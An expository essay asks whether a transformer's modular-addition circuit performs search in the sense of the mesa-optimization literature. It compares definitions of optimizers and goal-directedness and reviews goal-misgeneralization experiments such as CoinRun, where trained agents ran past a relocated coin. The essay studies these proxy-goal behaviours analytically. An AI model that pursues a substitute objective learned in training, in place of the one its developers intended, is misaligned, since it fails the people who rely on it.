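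The Pizza algorithm makes mistakes on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite each other on a circle, and using several circles compensates for this. The network got 32.8 percent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three. The ordinary transformer got every sum right with three.

Zhong and colleagues moved between the two designs by adjusting how far attention could vary. The networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly abruptly, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Many networks used neither. Among networks with perfect held-out accuracy, only about a third of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles by a strict criterion, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve, and how those networks add remained unexplained. Since many of these networks had restricted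 attention, these results don't contradict what Nanda and his co-authors found in ordinary transformers. But a perfect test score isn't enough to tell which algorithm a network uses.

### Two accounts of the same network

Clock addition is a simple example of a *group*, a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every combination can be undone. The 120 ways of reordering five objects also form a group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks without attention on this group and others, and proposed a single algorithm for all of them.

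In their account, the network represents each member of the group as a matrix, a square grid of numbers that describes a transformation such as a rotation. It multiplies the matrices for *a* and *b*. For each possible answer *c*, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes *c* and adds the numbers on the diagonal. This total is greatest when *c* is the right answer. On a clock the matrices are rotations and the total is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the procedure for the 113-hour clock would be a special case of this one.

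Chughtai and colleagues' evidence resembles the evidence for the clock. For reorderings of five objects, totals from two families of matrices explained 84.8 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Using only that part of the scores reduced the loss by 70 percent, and removing the rest had no effect on it. Different networks used different families, which they take to mean that networks share general principles but not specific circuits.

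Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron responded to *cosets*, which are certain equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. For instance, all the reorderings that move a given object to a given place form a coset. They found no matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case of tracking whether a reordering is even or odd.

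One such neuron might help determine whether the combined reordering moves the first object to the fifth place. This happens exactly when the place where the first reordering puts the object is the same as the place from which the second reordering moves an object to the fifth. The neuron receives one number for each of these two places, and its weights make the numbers cancel if the places match. A neuron outputs zero when its total is negative, so detecting every mismatch requires a second neuron with the signs reversed. Answering 25 such questions, one for each pairing of an object with a place, is enough to identify the combined reordering.

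Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on reorderings of five objects. In 126 of them, removing every neuron that did not follow the coset pattern left the accuracy unchanged. They also predicted from their account that reversing the sign of both inputs to the neurons would do no harm, because the two numbers would still cancel, but that reversing only one would make the network fail. Accuracy was 100 percent in the first case and zero in the second. They expected that replacing each neuron's response with an absolute value would improve performance, since one neuron could then do what had taken two, and the loss did fall.

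They see no reason why the matrix account would predict that last result, so it is their strongest experimental evidence. They also prove that scores based on the number of cosets two reorderings share correlate with the matrix totals. Most of the earlier evidence therefore fits both accounts, and they report that they could not reproduce the rest. They agree that the matrix algorithm would solve the task, but argue that these networks don't use it.

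The episode also matters for the clock, because much of the evidence there also consists of good fits and of ablations that remove whatever is irrelevant under the theory. Such results can support two theories at once if the same part of the network matters in both. The interventions that distinguished the competing theories in that episode were ones for which their predictions differed. Stander and colleagues found the work difficult even in the favorable case of a small network, where they could test every possible input and had a complete mathematical theory of the task.

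### Looking for a common description

Cosets can't explain the 113-hour clock directly, because a group with a prime number of members doesn't divide into smaller blocks of this kind. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) instead uses *approximate cosets*, sets of hours that are almost evenly spaced. In a Pizza network on a 59-hour clock, for example, a neuron with frequency 15 that responds strongly to one hour also responds strongly to the hours four away on either side, since 59/15 is about 3.9.

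According to this account, the network combines such sets in the manner of the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, although several numbers meet each condition alone. The frequencies on the 113-hour clock narrow the candidates in a similar way. Frequency 14 gives hours 5 and 21 nearly the same score as hour 13, but frequency 35 gives them much lower scores. The comparison is only approximate, because a wave gives nearby hours graded scores instead of dividing them into those that fit and those that don't.

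The 2025 paper applies this description to both a Clock network and a Pizza network and finds the same pattern in each. The two algorithms still differ in detail. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), a Clock circuit needs products of the two embeddings, while a Pizza circuit starts by adding them. Whether they count as one algorithm or two depends on how much of this detail the description should include. The detail matters for predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong, because only the Pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

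The waves may come more from the task than from the usual way of training. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports an experiment that used a different training procedure on a two-layer network whose neurons square their inputs. The square of a sum includes the product of the two terms, so such a network can multiply without attention. It learned modular addition with a small test error, and its weights again took the form of waves.

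## Does the modular addition circuit search?

The network that adds modulo 113 finishes each calculation by scoring all 113 possible answers and returning the one with the highest score. A search program could finish the same way. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), which uses this network as a case study, says the last step "essentially checks, for each c", whether that answer matches the sum.

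The 2019 definition of an optimizer fits the circuit if read loosely. The definition allows the search space to consist of possible outputs, which here are the numbers from 0 to 112. The objective is the score, which is highest for the right answer. The network also represents this objective very explicitly. Nanda and colleagues report that the final weights, or *readout*, consist almost entirely of cosines and sines at the five key frequencies, and that the remainder has less than 0.55 percent of the weights' overall size.

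Demski's blog post *Selection vs Control*, written in response to the 2019 account, also seems to allow this. He uses "selection" for optimization that chooses among explicitly given options. The most basic kind is a filter, which goes through the options once, accepting some and rejecting others. He also describes an extreme case in which options are so easy to evaluate that one can check them all and output the best, as the last step of the circuit does.

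### The sum comes before the scores

The network works out the sum before it scores any hour. The readout receives ten quantities, a cosine and a sine of *w*(*a* + *b*) for each key frequency, and Nanda et al. describe the scores as "a linear function of the already-computed values". Those ten quantities determine the answer without any comparison between hours. The arctangent function can turn a cosine and a sine into an angle, and in the 7-hour example that angle was already the position of hour 1.

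The same works on the 113-hour clock. At frequency 14, the sum 55 + 71 has an angle of 69/113 of a turn. Multiplying 69 by 105 and dividing by 113 leaves a remainder of 13, the right answer. (The multiplier is 105 because 14 × 105 leaves a remainder of 1.)

So the readout decodes the answer from angles into one of 113 output symbols. The hours are only 3.2 degrees apart on the circle, and the network's waves are approximate, so a small error in a single angle could point to the wrong hour. Adding up the scores from five frequencies makes such errors much less likely to change the answer. The decoding formula alone is enough to do the readout. When Nanda and his co-authors replaced the network's actual scores with a weighted sum of the five predicted waves, the loss on held-out sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

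The addition circuit differs from a route planner because its target, hour 13, is also its answer, while a destination does not specify the route to it.

An example in Flint's *The ground of optimization* suggests a way to see this difference. A program computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still reaches the right result, because the next step measures the new estimate's error and corrects it. Most computer code would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote an important variable.

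The addition circuit behaves like most code. If someone replaced the ten quantities for 55 + 71 with those for hour 40, the readout would return 40, according to the formulas, because no later part of the network checks the answer against 55 and 71. If the readout has an objective at all, it is to match the sum the earlier parts computed, even if that sum is wrong.

The readout also scores all 113 hours in one step, so no score can affect which hour is scored next. In Demski's typical case of selection, a procedure constructs an option, gets feedback on it and tries again. In some addition networks, the scores would be useless as feedback anyway. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* mentions that one-layer networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as there are hours, which would be 56 on this clock. If all 56 count equally,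 the right hour scores 56 and every wrong hour scores −0.5, so a wrong hour's score doesn't indicate which of the other hours is right.

Lack of feedback alone doesn't rule out search. A planner that lists five routes, adds up the length of each and picks the shortest also works in one pass, and it would be odd to deny that it searches. The planner can measure each route before it knows which is shortest, but the addition circuit needs the sum before it can score any candidate answer.

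Other training settings lead to other circuits, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* notes, but this argument covers several of them. Pizza networks and the networks that Stander and colleagues studied also end by taking weighted sums of their neurons' outputs. Nobody yet knows what happens before the last step in the networks whose method of adding remains unexplained.

### What else would count

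Another problem with the loose reading is that it counts as optimizers some systems that the 2019 paper excludes. An image classifier scores every available label and returns the one with the highest score, yet Hubinger and colleagues say that such classifiers do not, in general, optimize. *Searching for Search*, a set of notes on how to detect learned search, observes that a classifier narrows a huge range of possible images down to a single label, layer by layer, but that this doesn't seem to be the kind of optimization people worry about.

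On the loose reading, even a lookup table would be an optimizer. A model could store 113 scores for each of the 12,769 sums, about 1.4 million numbers in all, and return the answer with the highest score. But "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) says that a model like this, which independently learns the correct output for every input, "will never be a mesa-optimizer".

A broader definition of search could also include an attention step, since it compares many inputs and gives them different weights. It could include sparse linear regression too, a statistical method that looks for a few variables that together predict an outcome. The case for regression is stronger, because fitting it means minimizing a stated error. Under such a definition, all language models would be optimizers simply because they produce output by scoring every possible next word or piece of a word.

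Ending with a ranking doesn't rule out search either. Hubinger and his co-authors give TreeQN as an example of what an optimizer inside a neural network might look like. TreeQN is a game-playing agent whose designers built a tree search into its network. It predicts where sequences of actions would lead and uses those predictions to estimate the value of each available action. The search happens while the network computes these values, so looking only at the final choice of the highest value would not reveal it.

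The ordinary meaning of "optimizer" doesn't settle the dispute. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define". Since the 2019 definition concerns a system's internal mechanism, applying it requires tests of that mechanism.

### Four tests

Four tests follow fairly naturally from the wording of the 2019 definition. The table shows how a route-planning program would pass each one.

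| In the definition | Test | A route planner |
|---|---|---|
| a search space | Does the network represent several candidates? | It keeps a list of possible routes. |
| elements that score high | Does a separable part of the network score them? | One function adds up the length of any route. |
| an explicitly represented objective | Can one exchange the objective? | With tolls in place of distances, it finds the cheapest route. |
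| searching | Does more computation lead to better answers? | With more time, it may find a shorter route. |

The definition does not mention exchanging the objective or adding computation, but both are reasonable tests for search. If part of a network represents the objective, changing that part should change what the network searches for while the rest keeps working. A search that has examined only some of its options can usually improve if it has the computation to examine more.

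The circuit passes the test for candidates in a weak sense. The readout contains a cosine and a sine for each of the 113 possible answers at each key frequency, and the network produces a score for each answer. But the list of answers is the same for every sum, and the network doesn't construct any of them for a particular sum.

The readout, which scores the possible answers, is a set of weights that researchers can study by itself. However, it scores answers only by comparing them with a sum that another part of the network has computed. No part of the network could judge a proposed answer to 55 + 71 without first adding the two numbers.

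The circuit fails the *more computation* test. It scores all 113 hours in a single run, and running the readout again would give the same scores. More frequencies would increase the right hour's lead, but training determines which frequencies the network has. Failing this test does not by itself rule out search, because the planner with five routes also fails it once it has measured all five.

### Changing what the circuit computes

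In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposes a practical use for exchanging an objective. He assumes that an AI system contains a search process that can work toward different targets. Researchers would find that process and the system's internal concept of what they want it to aim for, then rewire the search to use that concept as its target. He calls this retargeting the search.

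The addition circuit can be redirected, but not very far. The derivation that follows is new here. It uses the formulas of Nanda and his co-authors and is not a report of an experiment. The score of hour *c* is

score(*c*) = Σ α [cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)]

where the sum runs over the key frequencies and α is the strength of each. The readout stores cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) as constants. Now choose a whole number *s* and shift the phase of every stored wave, so that the constants for hour *c* become cos(*w*(*c* − *s*)) and sin(*w*(*c* − *s*)). By the same identity as before, the new score is

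score(*c*) = Σ α cos(*w*(*a* + *b* + *s* − *c*))

which is highest when *c* equals *a* + *b* + *s* on the clock. The network now computes *a* + *b* + *s*. For 3 + 5 on the 7-hour clock with *s* = 2, the scores move two places to the right:

| Hour *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |
| Shifted total | −0.28 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |

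The highest score is now at hour 3, which is 3 + 5 + 2 on this clock. Each hour's new constants are the old constants for the hour *s* places earlier, so the result does not depend on how well the waves fit. Moving all of the readout's weights this way will make any trained network that answers 13 answer 13 + *s* instead.

There are 113 possible shifts, including the one that changes nothing. *Searching for Search* asks whether one could make an addition network treat 2 + 2 as 5 without destroying its ability to do arithmetic. The shifts give a partial answer, since a shift of 1 does this but also makes every other sum one too high.

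One can also reassign the 113 outputs in any other order. Specifying a shift takes less than 7 bits, while specifying an arbitrary order takes about 612. An arbitrary order amounts to a new table of answers that someone has written and attached to the network. The same can be done to an image classifier, where swapping the "cat" and "dog" labels makes it call cats dogs.

Changing the readout can't make it compute anything that depends on more than the sum. It receives the same ten quantities for 55 + 71 as for 60 + 66, since both sums are 13 on the 113-hour clock. But 55 × 71 is 63 on that clock and 60 × 66 is 5, so a readout that uses only these quantities can't multiply. It also can't return the larger of the two numbers, which is 71 in the first pair and 66 in the second.

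Changing the embedding as well allows somewhat more. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a one-layer transformer trained to multiply on a 113-hour clock reduces multiplication to addition by using *discrete logarithms*. This means writing each number except 0 as a power of some fixed number and adding the exponents on a 112-hour clock. With 3 as the fixed number, 81 is the 4th power and 17 is the 5th, because 243 leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. Their product is therefore the 9th power, which is 21. In principle, one could turn an adding circuit into a multiplying one by giving each number the angle of its exponent, but this would mean rewriting the tables at both ends of the network, and the part in between would still only add angles.

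### How easily must the objective change?

The blog post *a new definition of optimizer 1* defines optimizers by this kind of exchange. A system is an optimizer if, for a very wide variety of objectives, some concrete change would make it score unusually well on that objective, and the change has a significantly shorter description than a suitable system built from scratch. The reasoning is that an optimizer must run some optimization algorithm, so one can change the part that serves as its objective and keep the rest. For example, one could briefly describe a change to a human's desires that would make that person devoted to making paperclips, but no similarly short description would work for a toaster.

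The addition circuit meets the condition about length for the 113 shifts, because "add 5 to every answer" is a much shorter instruction than a full set of weights for computing *a* + *b* + 5. The circuit fails the condition about variety, because all the new objectives are still addition with a constant. The post also gives an informal version of these conditions, in which an optimizer performs well on some objective "for a reason that generalizes". The circuit does a little better by this standard, since the reason it can add also explains how a network can multiply, but that explanation covers only tasks that are equivalent to moving around a circle.

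The post acknowledges weaknesses in this proposal. It does not precisely define phrases such as "reasonably short". A system with a separate, unrelated method for every objective would count as an optimizer, although the post suggests this probably does not matter, because such a system would be powerful enough to deserve attention anyway. The definition could also miss a real optimizer if its objective were so entangled with the rest of the mechanism that it was hard to change. This last possibility is a serious concern for trained networks, because training does not particularly favor objectives that are easy to change.

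Redirecting a system also doesn't show that it searches, since even a thermostat can be redirected by turning its dial. *Searching for Goals*, a study inspired by Wentworth's proposal, looked for goals inside a small game-playing agent and tried to make the agent pursue different ones. It concluded that the agent had "goal-conditioned reflexes" that could be at least partly redirected, but no redirectable long-range reasoning toward goals. Failing the exchange test over a wide range of objectives is therefore more informative than passing it over a narrow range.

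### Why a strict reading needs a reason

The circuit is an optimizer if "search" means only scoring a set of options and taking the best, but not if the scores must also help find an answer the system doesn't already have. The 2019 definition doesn't state this second requirement, so anyone who adds it should be able to justify it.

One reason is that it preserves the paper's judgments about classifiers and lookup tables. This gives it some support, but those judgments could be mistaken.

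A better reason to exclude the readout comes from the purpose of the definition. Search matters in the 2019 account because it is a likely source of coherent and possibly unsafe objectives, and the readout doesn't produce such objectives. It can't find a new way to reach its objective when circumstances change, and it will pick the wrong hour if the earlier layers supply the wrong angles. If a label covers this readout, every image classifier and a table of stored scores, we can learn almost nothing from it about whether a system is dangerous.

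If danger is the reason, though, it is also a reason to give search less importance. Demski points out that a guided missile may use a simple model of the world and calculate its course by explicit formulas. It would then have no goal in the 2019 sense, but it would still hit its target. *A new definition of optimizer 1* describes a hypothetical alien drone that takes over planets by reflex alone, and suggests looking directly for dangerous abilities. By that standard, the addition circuit is harmless because it can only output the result of a modular addition.

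Someone who sees search and fixed calculation as two ends of a continuum still needs a reason to place the circuit near one end, and has to apply the same reason to other networks. A chess network that scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one ends its calculation the same way the addition circuit does, so this last step can't be evidence of search in chess unless it is also evidence of search in addition.

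## Bottle caps, a coin-collecting agent and goals read off behavior

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan objected to definitions that identify an optimizer by what it achieves, without examining its inside. Under one such definition, a system optimizes for an outcome if that outcome occurs far more than it would if the system were missing or behaved at random. A bottle with its cap on keeps its water much more reliably than one without a cap, so this definition makes the cap an optimizer for keeping water in. Filan regards the cap as a rigid object whose designer did all the optimizing.

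He concedes that some definitions avoid the bottle cap example by excluding anything with a simpler description, such as "a rigid object of a certain shape". They don't exclude his other counterexample, his own liver, which is hard to describe. He could not earn money without a working liver, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to imagine anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. By the proposed definition, his liver therefore optimizes for his bank balance, though it seems more accurate to say that it removes toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion.

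Filan wanted a definition that people could apply to a program's code before running it, partly so they could avoid running dangerous optimizers. He concluded that the definition should refer to the algorithm inside the system. In a later review of his argument, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition.

### Every system maximizes something

Hubinger and colleagues reused the bottle cap example and introduced the term *behavioral objective* for the objective that a system appears to pursue, judging by its behavior alone. More formally, it is the objective that a perfect version of *inverse reinforcement learning* would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from someone's actions to a reward that those actions would maximize.

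The difficulty is that such a reward always exists. If π(*s*) is the action that a system takes in situation *s*, one can define

O(*s*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = π(*s*), and 0 otherwise

and the system maximizes O perfectly. A bottle cap succeeds completely at behaving like a bottle cap. An adding network that answers 13 for 55 + 71 maximizes its own version of O, and a faulty network that answers 14 maximizes another. Hubinger and his co-authors call it "neither interesting nor useful" to know that a system optimizes an objective like this. One has to know the system's behavior already to write the objective down, so it can't predict anything new.

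"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that an optimizer should have a more meaningful behavioral objective, because it selects its outputs to advance a particular goal. But a meaningful behavioral objective alone doesn't show that a system is an optimizer.

### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. In what he calls the physical stance, we predict what a system will do from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. In the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what such an agent would do.

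Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) discuss some of his examples in *Agents and Devices*. Someone who thinks that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so it is easier to predict its path with Newton's laws. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "it tries to keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple and predict the same behavior.

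Filan thinks this approach fails for programs whose code is available. Anyone with the code can compute the program's behavior directly, without attributing a goal to it. Whether a system has goals would then depend on how much the observer knows. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their measure subjective.

Their measure compares two kinds of description. A *device* description gives the output that follows each input. An *agent* description names a goal and predicts that the system will mostly take the best actions for reaching it. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule

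P(agent | behavior) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where M_agent is the probability of the observed behavior averaged over all the goals under consideration, and M_device is the same average over all the devices.

The experiments apply this to a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons, which are the possible goals. A device reacts only to its own last move and whatever is in the square ahead. The experimenters chose the triangle's paths themselves. The table shows the negative logarithms of M_device and M_agent, so a lower number means a better prediction.

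| Path | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, with probability 0.92 |

For the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions give the path a probability of about 1 in 82,000, and the device descriptions about 1 in 77 million. The formula then gives a probability of 0.999 that the triangle is an agent. The triangle counts as an agent even when it takes the long detour to the blue balloon, because simple reactions would be unlikely to produce a path that ends there.

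A system can have a high probability of agency without searching. Orseau and his co-authors give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that combined trained networks with a hand-written tree search. One of those networks, the policy network, plays at a high level without the search. Orseau and his co-authors call this network entirely reactive, yet "it wants to win at the game of go" describes it far more simply than its long list of weights does.

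For the network that adds on a 113-hour clock, the verdict depends on which devices are on the list. Suppose that shorter descriptions start out with higher probability, as in the most general version of the method, and that the only devices are tables of answers. A table of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits, while "it tries to give the right sum" takes very few, so the agent description is far more probable. Now add the device "it adds the numbers and subtracts 113 if necessary". It predicts the same answers and is at least as short, because stating the goal of giving the right sum requires specifying what the right sum is. The agent description then loses its whole advantage, which it had only because the list omitted this compact rule.

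### Systems that return to a target

Flint's square-root program corrects its estimate after someone overwrites it, and Flint bases a definition on that kind of recovery. An *optimizing system* tends to move from a wide range of starting states, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way. The system includes the thing that does the optimizing, if there is one, and whatever it acts on.

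A ball in a valley is a weak optimizing system, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Adding a robot that pushes the ball over obstacles makes the system robust to many more disturbances. A growing tree is also an optimizing system, although no separate part of it does the optimizing. Billiard balls in motion are not, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite isn't either, since it follows a different orbit after a push.

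This definition gives sensible answers for both of Filan's counterexamples. The water in the capped bottle starts and ends inside it, so the target set is no smaller than the starting set. If someone moves a drop outside, nothing brings it back. In the liver example, the optimizing system is the whole person at work in an economy, and the definition gives no reason to credit the liver with the goal of making money.

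The adding network is not an optimizer by Flint's standard. It computes its answer in a single forward pass, like the face-recognition network he gives as an example of an AI system that is not an optimizing system. The process that trained the adding network is a better candidate, because if someone slightly altered the weights during training, further gradient descent would tend to reduce the loss again.

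Flint's definition classifies some systems differently from the 2019 one. A ball in a valley satisfies it without representing an objective. A program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation does not satisfy it, because the program has no running estimate that could recover from a disturbance, though many people would say it optimizes. The definition is useful for judging how hard it would be to stop a system from reaching some state, but it does not describe how the system gets there.

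### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They begin with a possible goal, in the form of a function that assigns a value to each outcome. For every level of success at that goal, they construct the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. They then find which of these policies best predicts the system's actual behavior, and measure how much better it predicts than random guessing. For a single decision with *n* options, the measure is

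MEG = max E[ log π\*(action | situation) − log(1/*n*) ]

where the maximum is over the constructed policies π\*, and E is the average over the system's actual behavior. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. A mouse that moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time is best predicted by a policy that does the same, so the calculation, with natural logarithms, is

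0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always moves away from it gets the same score, because the measure depends on how unlikely the result is to be an accident, whether the mouse succeeds or fails.

In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues found that an optimal policy scored lower on goal-directedness when they enlarged the target area. Many policies do well at an easy goal, so doing well at it is weak evidence that a system pursues it.

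The result depends heavily on what the goal may refer to. If it may refer to the system's own actions, and the set of possible goals is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is another form of the problem with "do what it does". For example, if the goal is "give the right sum", an adding network that never errs scores log 113, or 4.73, the maximum for 113 options. A stored table with the same answers gets the same score, and so does a network that always answers one hour too high if the goal is "give one more than the sum".

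MacDermott and his co-authors avoid the trivial result by letting researchers leave out the system's own actions and consider only goals about other things. They prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't influence. In modular addition, the answer affects nothing else, so the adding network then scores zero. The network can therefore score as maximally goal-directed or not goal-directed at all, depending on whether the researcher decides beforehand to leave out its actions.

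Saying that the network wants the right sum would tell us more than saying that it adds if the two descriptions predicted different behavior. They predict the same answers for all 12,769 sums. They differ for a damaged network, because one that wanted the right sum and had other ways to find it might use them. When Nanda and his co-authors removed one of the network's key frequencies from its scores, its performance got much worse, as one would expect of an adder with a missing part. On the evidence so far, saying that the network wants the right sum either adds nothing or makes a false prediction.

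### The agent that ran past the coin

Attributing a goal to a system can be more informative when the system acts in an environment, because an observer can then change what its actions lead to. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin.

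The experimenters trained agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that leads to reward. Each agent was a neural network that received the current image of the game and had no memory of earlier ones. Training used 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to get there reliably. The experimenters then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin on the way.

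Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, where the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on. They distinguish it from a capability failure, where the agent dies or gets stuck. "Get the coin" and "get to the right" earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training distinguished the two goals.

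Two other groups repeated the experiment. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues tested an agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved, and it collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A simple program that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down and to the right collected the coin in 55.50 percent of levels, just by running into it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also saw it jump up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Their paper promotes their company's remedy for the problem, but these figures are for an agent trained without it.

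More varied training helped when it varied the coin's position. The 100,000 levels had different layouts, which taught the agents to get past obstacles but did not teach them to prefer the coin to the right-hand end. When Langosco and his co-authors placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents ignored it far less often. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent then collected coins anywhere in a level.

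### What the CoinRun experiments showed about the network

Langosco and his co-authors looked for more precise descriptions of the agent's behavioral objective. For example, the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply moving right. To test this, they made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going, as expected if its objective was to move right rather than to reach the wall.

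They also examined the network's *critic*, the output that estimates how much reward will follow. Its estimates guide the training of the *actor*, the output that chooses the moves. The researchers compared the critic's estimates with and without a visible coin, using 950 images from different stages of levels. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Maps of which parts of the image most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, though the researchers caution that such maps are often hard to interpret.

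The critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the permeable wall, while the actor kept moving right. Neither matched the intended goal. The agent's moves did not maximize the critic's score, but someone looking inside the network might mistake the critic for the agent's objective because it is a separable part that scores situations. To show that a network acts on an objective, one has to find the objective and also show that it determines the choice of action.

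These experiments give little evidence about how the actor picks its moves. It could have learned reactions to what is on the screen, or it could compare possible moves within each forward pass. It has no memory, so it would have to make any plan anew for each image. Langosco and his co-authors state that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization".

Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization does not settle the matter either. It uses the agent-or-device formula and requires that agent descriptions fit the behavior better than device descriptions while the reward is low. They tested it on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The formula assigned a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent to paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, and 0.07 to paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. A stored table of the best direction from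 every square would have produced the efficient paths without any planning, but the devices' only input was the kind of square they faced, so none of them could use such a table. In this test, the formula therefore distinguishes competent from incompetent behavior but does not show what produces the competence.

### Keys, chests and wrong goals without search

In CoinRun, the intended goal and its substitute always coincided during training. Langosco and his co-authors also built a game in which the two differed even during training. The agent moves through a maze with keys and chests, each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns reward. Keys were scarce during training, when there were twice as many chests as keys, but the test had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the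 keys were useless.

Sometimes the agent also tried to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode doing this. A planner that mistook the display for part of the maze could behave this way, but so could an agent with a simple tendency to move toward anything that looks like a key.

In another of their mazes, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead, it went for the gem in 89 percent of cases. This resembles the 2019 example of red doors, but here a real network followed color instead of shape.

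None of this behavior requires search. The random program that Armstrong and his co-authors used for comparison has no search, objective or learning, yet it runs past coins in much the same way as the trained agent. So wrong-goal behavior is evidence of a mesa-optimizer only if there is some reason to think that simpler mechanisms could not produce it. Showing that a network doesn't search also doesn't rule out wrong-goal behavior, since the CoinRun agent would still miss the coin even if it turned out to be only a collection of reflexes.

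### Is "mesa-optimizer" too narrow a term?

Barnett first proposed the game with keys and chests. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, he doubts that even humans, the standard example of learned optimizers, meet the 2019 definition, because presumably no part of the brain explicitly encodes an objective for the rest of it to maximize. He also describes a small network that goes to the nearest key. It does no explicit search, but he considers it equivalent to one that maximizes keys.

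He therefore recommends talking about "malign generalization", meaning that a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its intended objective does not. This drops what he calls "all unnecessary references to mesa optimization" and lets researchers observe the problem without first settling what counts as search. CoinRun supports him on this point, since researchers have studied, reproduced and reduced the failure without knowing how the actor works.

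One commenter on the post is uncertain but thinks that the most worrying systems do search internally, at least to the extent that humans do. If they do, knowing this could help, because researchers might then be able to separate a system into parts and study its objective. Another commenter sympathizes with Barnett and thinks that talk of mesa-optimization adds assumptions that the practical worry doesn't depend on.

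The better argument for keeping the narrower term is that search affects what a system does in new situations. Hubinger and his co-authors expect a mesa-optimizer to pursue its objective more robustly when conditions change, because it computes its behavior directly from that objective. A rule that merely produced the same behavior in training does not.

Even going to the nearest key is not quite the same as maximizing keys. Suppose an agent in a corridor has time for eight steps. One key is two steps to its left, and five keys are three, four, five, six and seven steps to its right. An agent that always goes to the nearest key turns left first and collects three keys. An agent that compares routes goes right and collects all five. In a corridor with keys on only one side, nobody could tell the two agents apart, though the difference would matter if keys were something people wanted to protect.

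This is a reason to have two terms, since the behavior and the mechanism can vary separately. Langosco and his co-authors use "goal misgeneralization" for the behavior and "mesa-optimization" for the mechanism. They also note that a mesa-optimizer with the right objective could still pursue it by undesirable means, a problem that a term for wrong goals would not cover.

For the CoinRun agent, "move right" and "find a way to the far right" describe the same behavior in most levels. They would differ in a level where the agent has to go left first to reach the right-hand end. An agent with only a reflex to move right would get stuck against the nearest wall, while one that searches over routes could find the detour.

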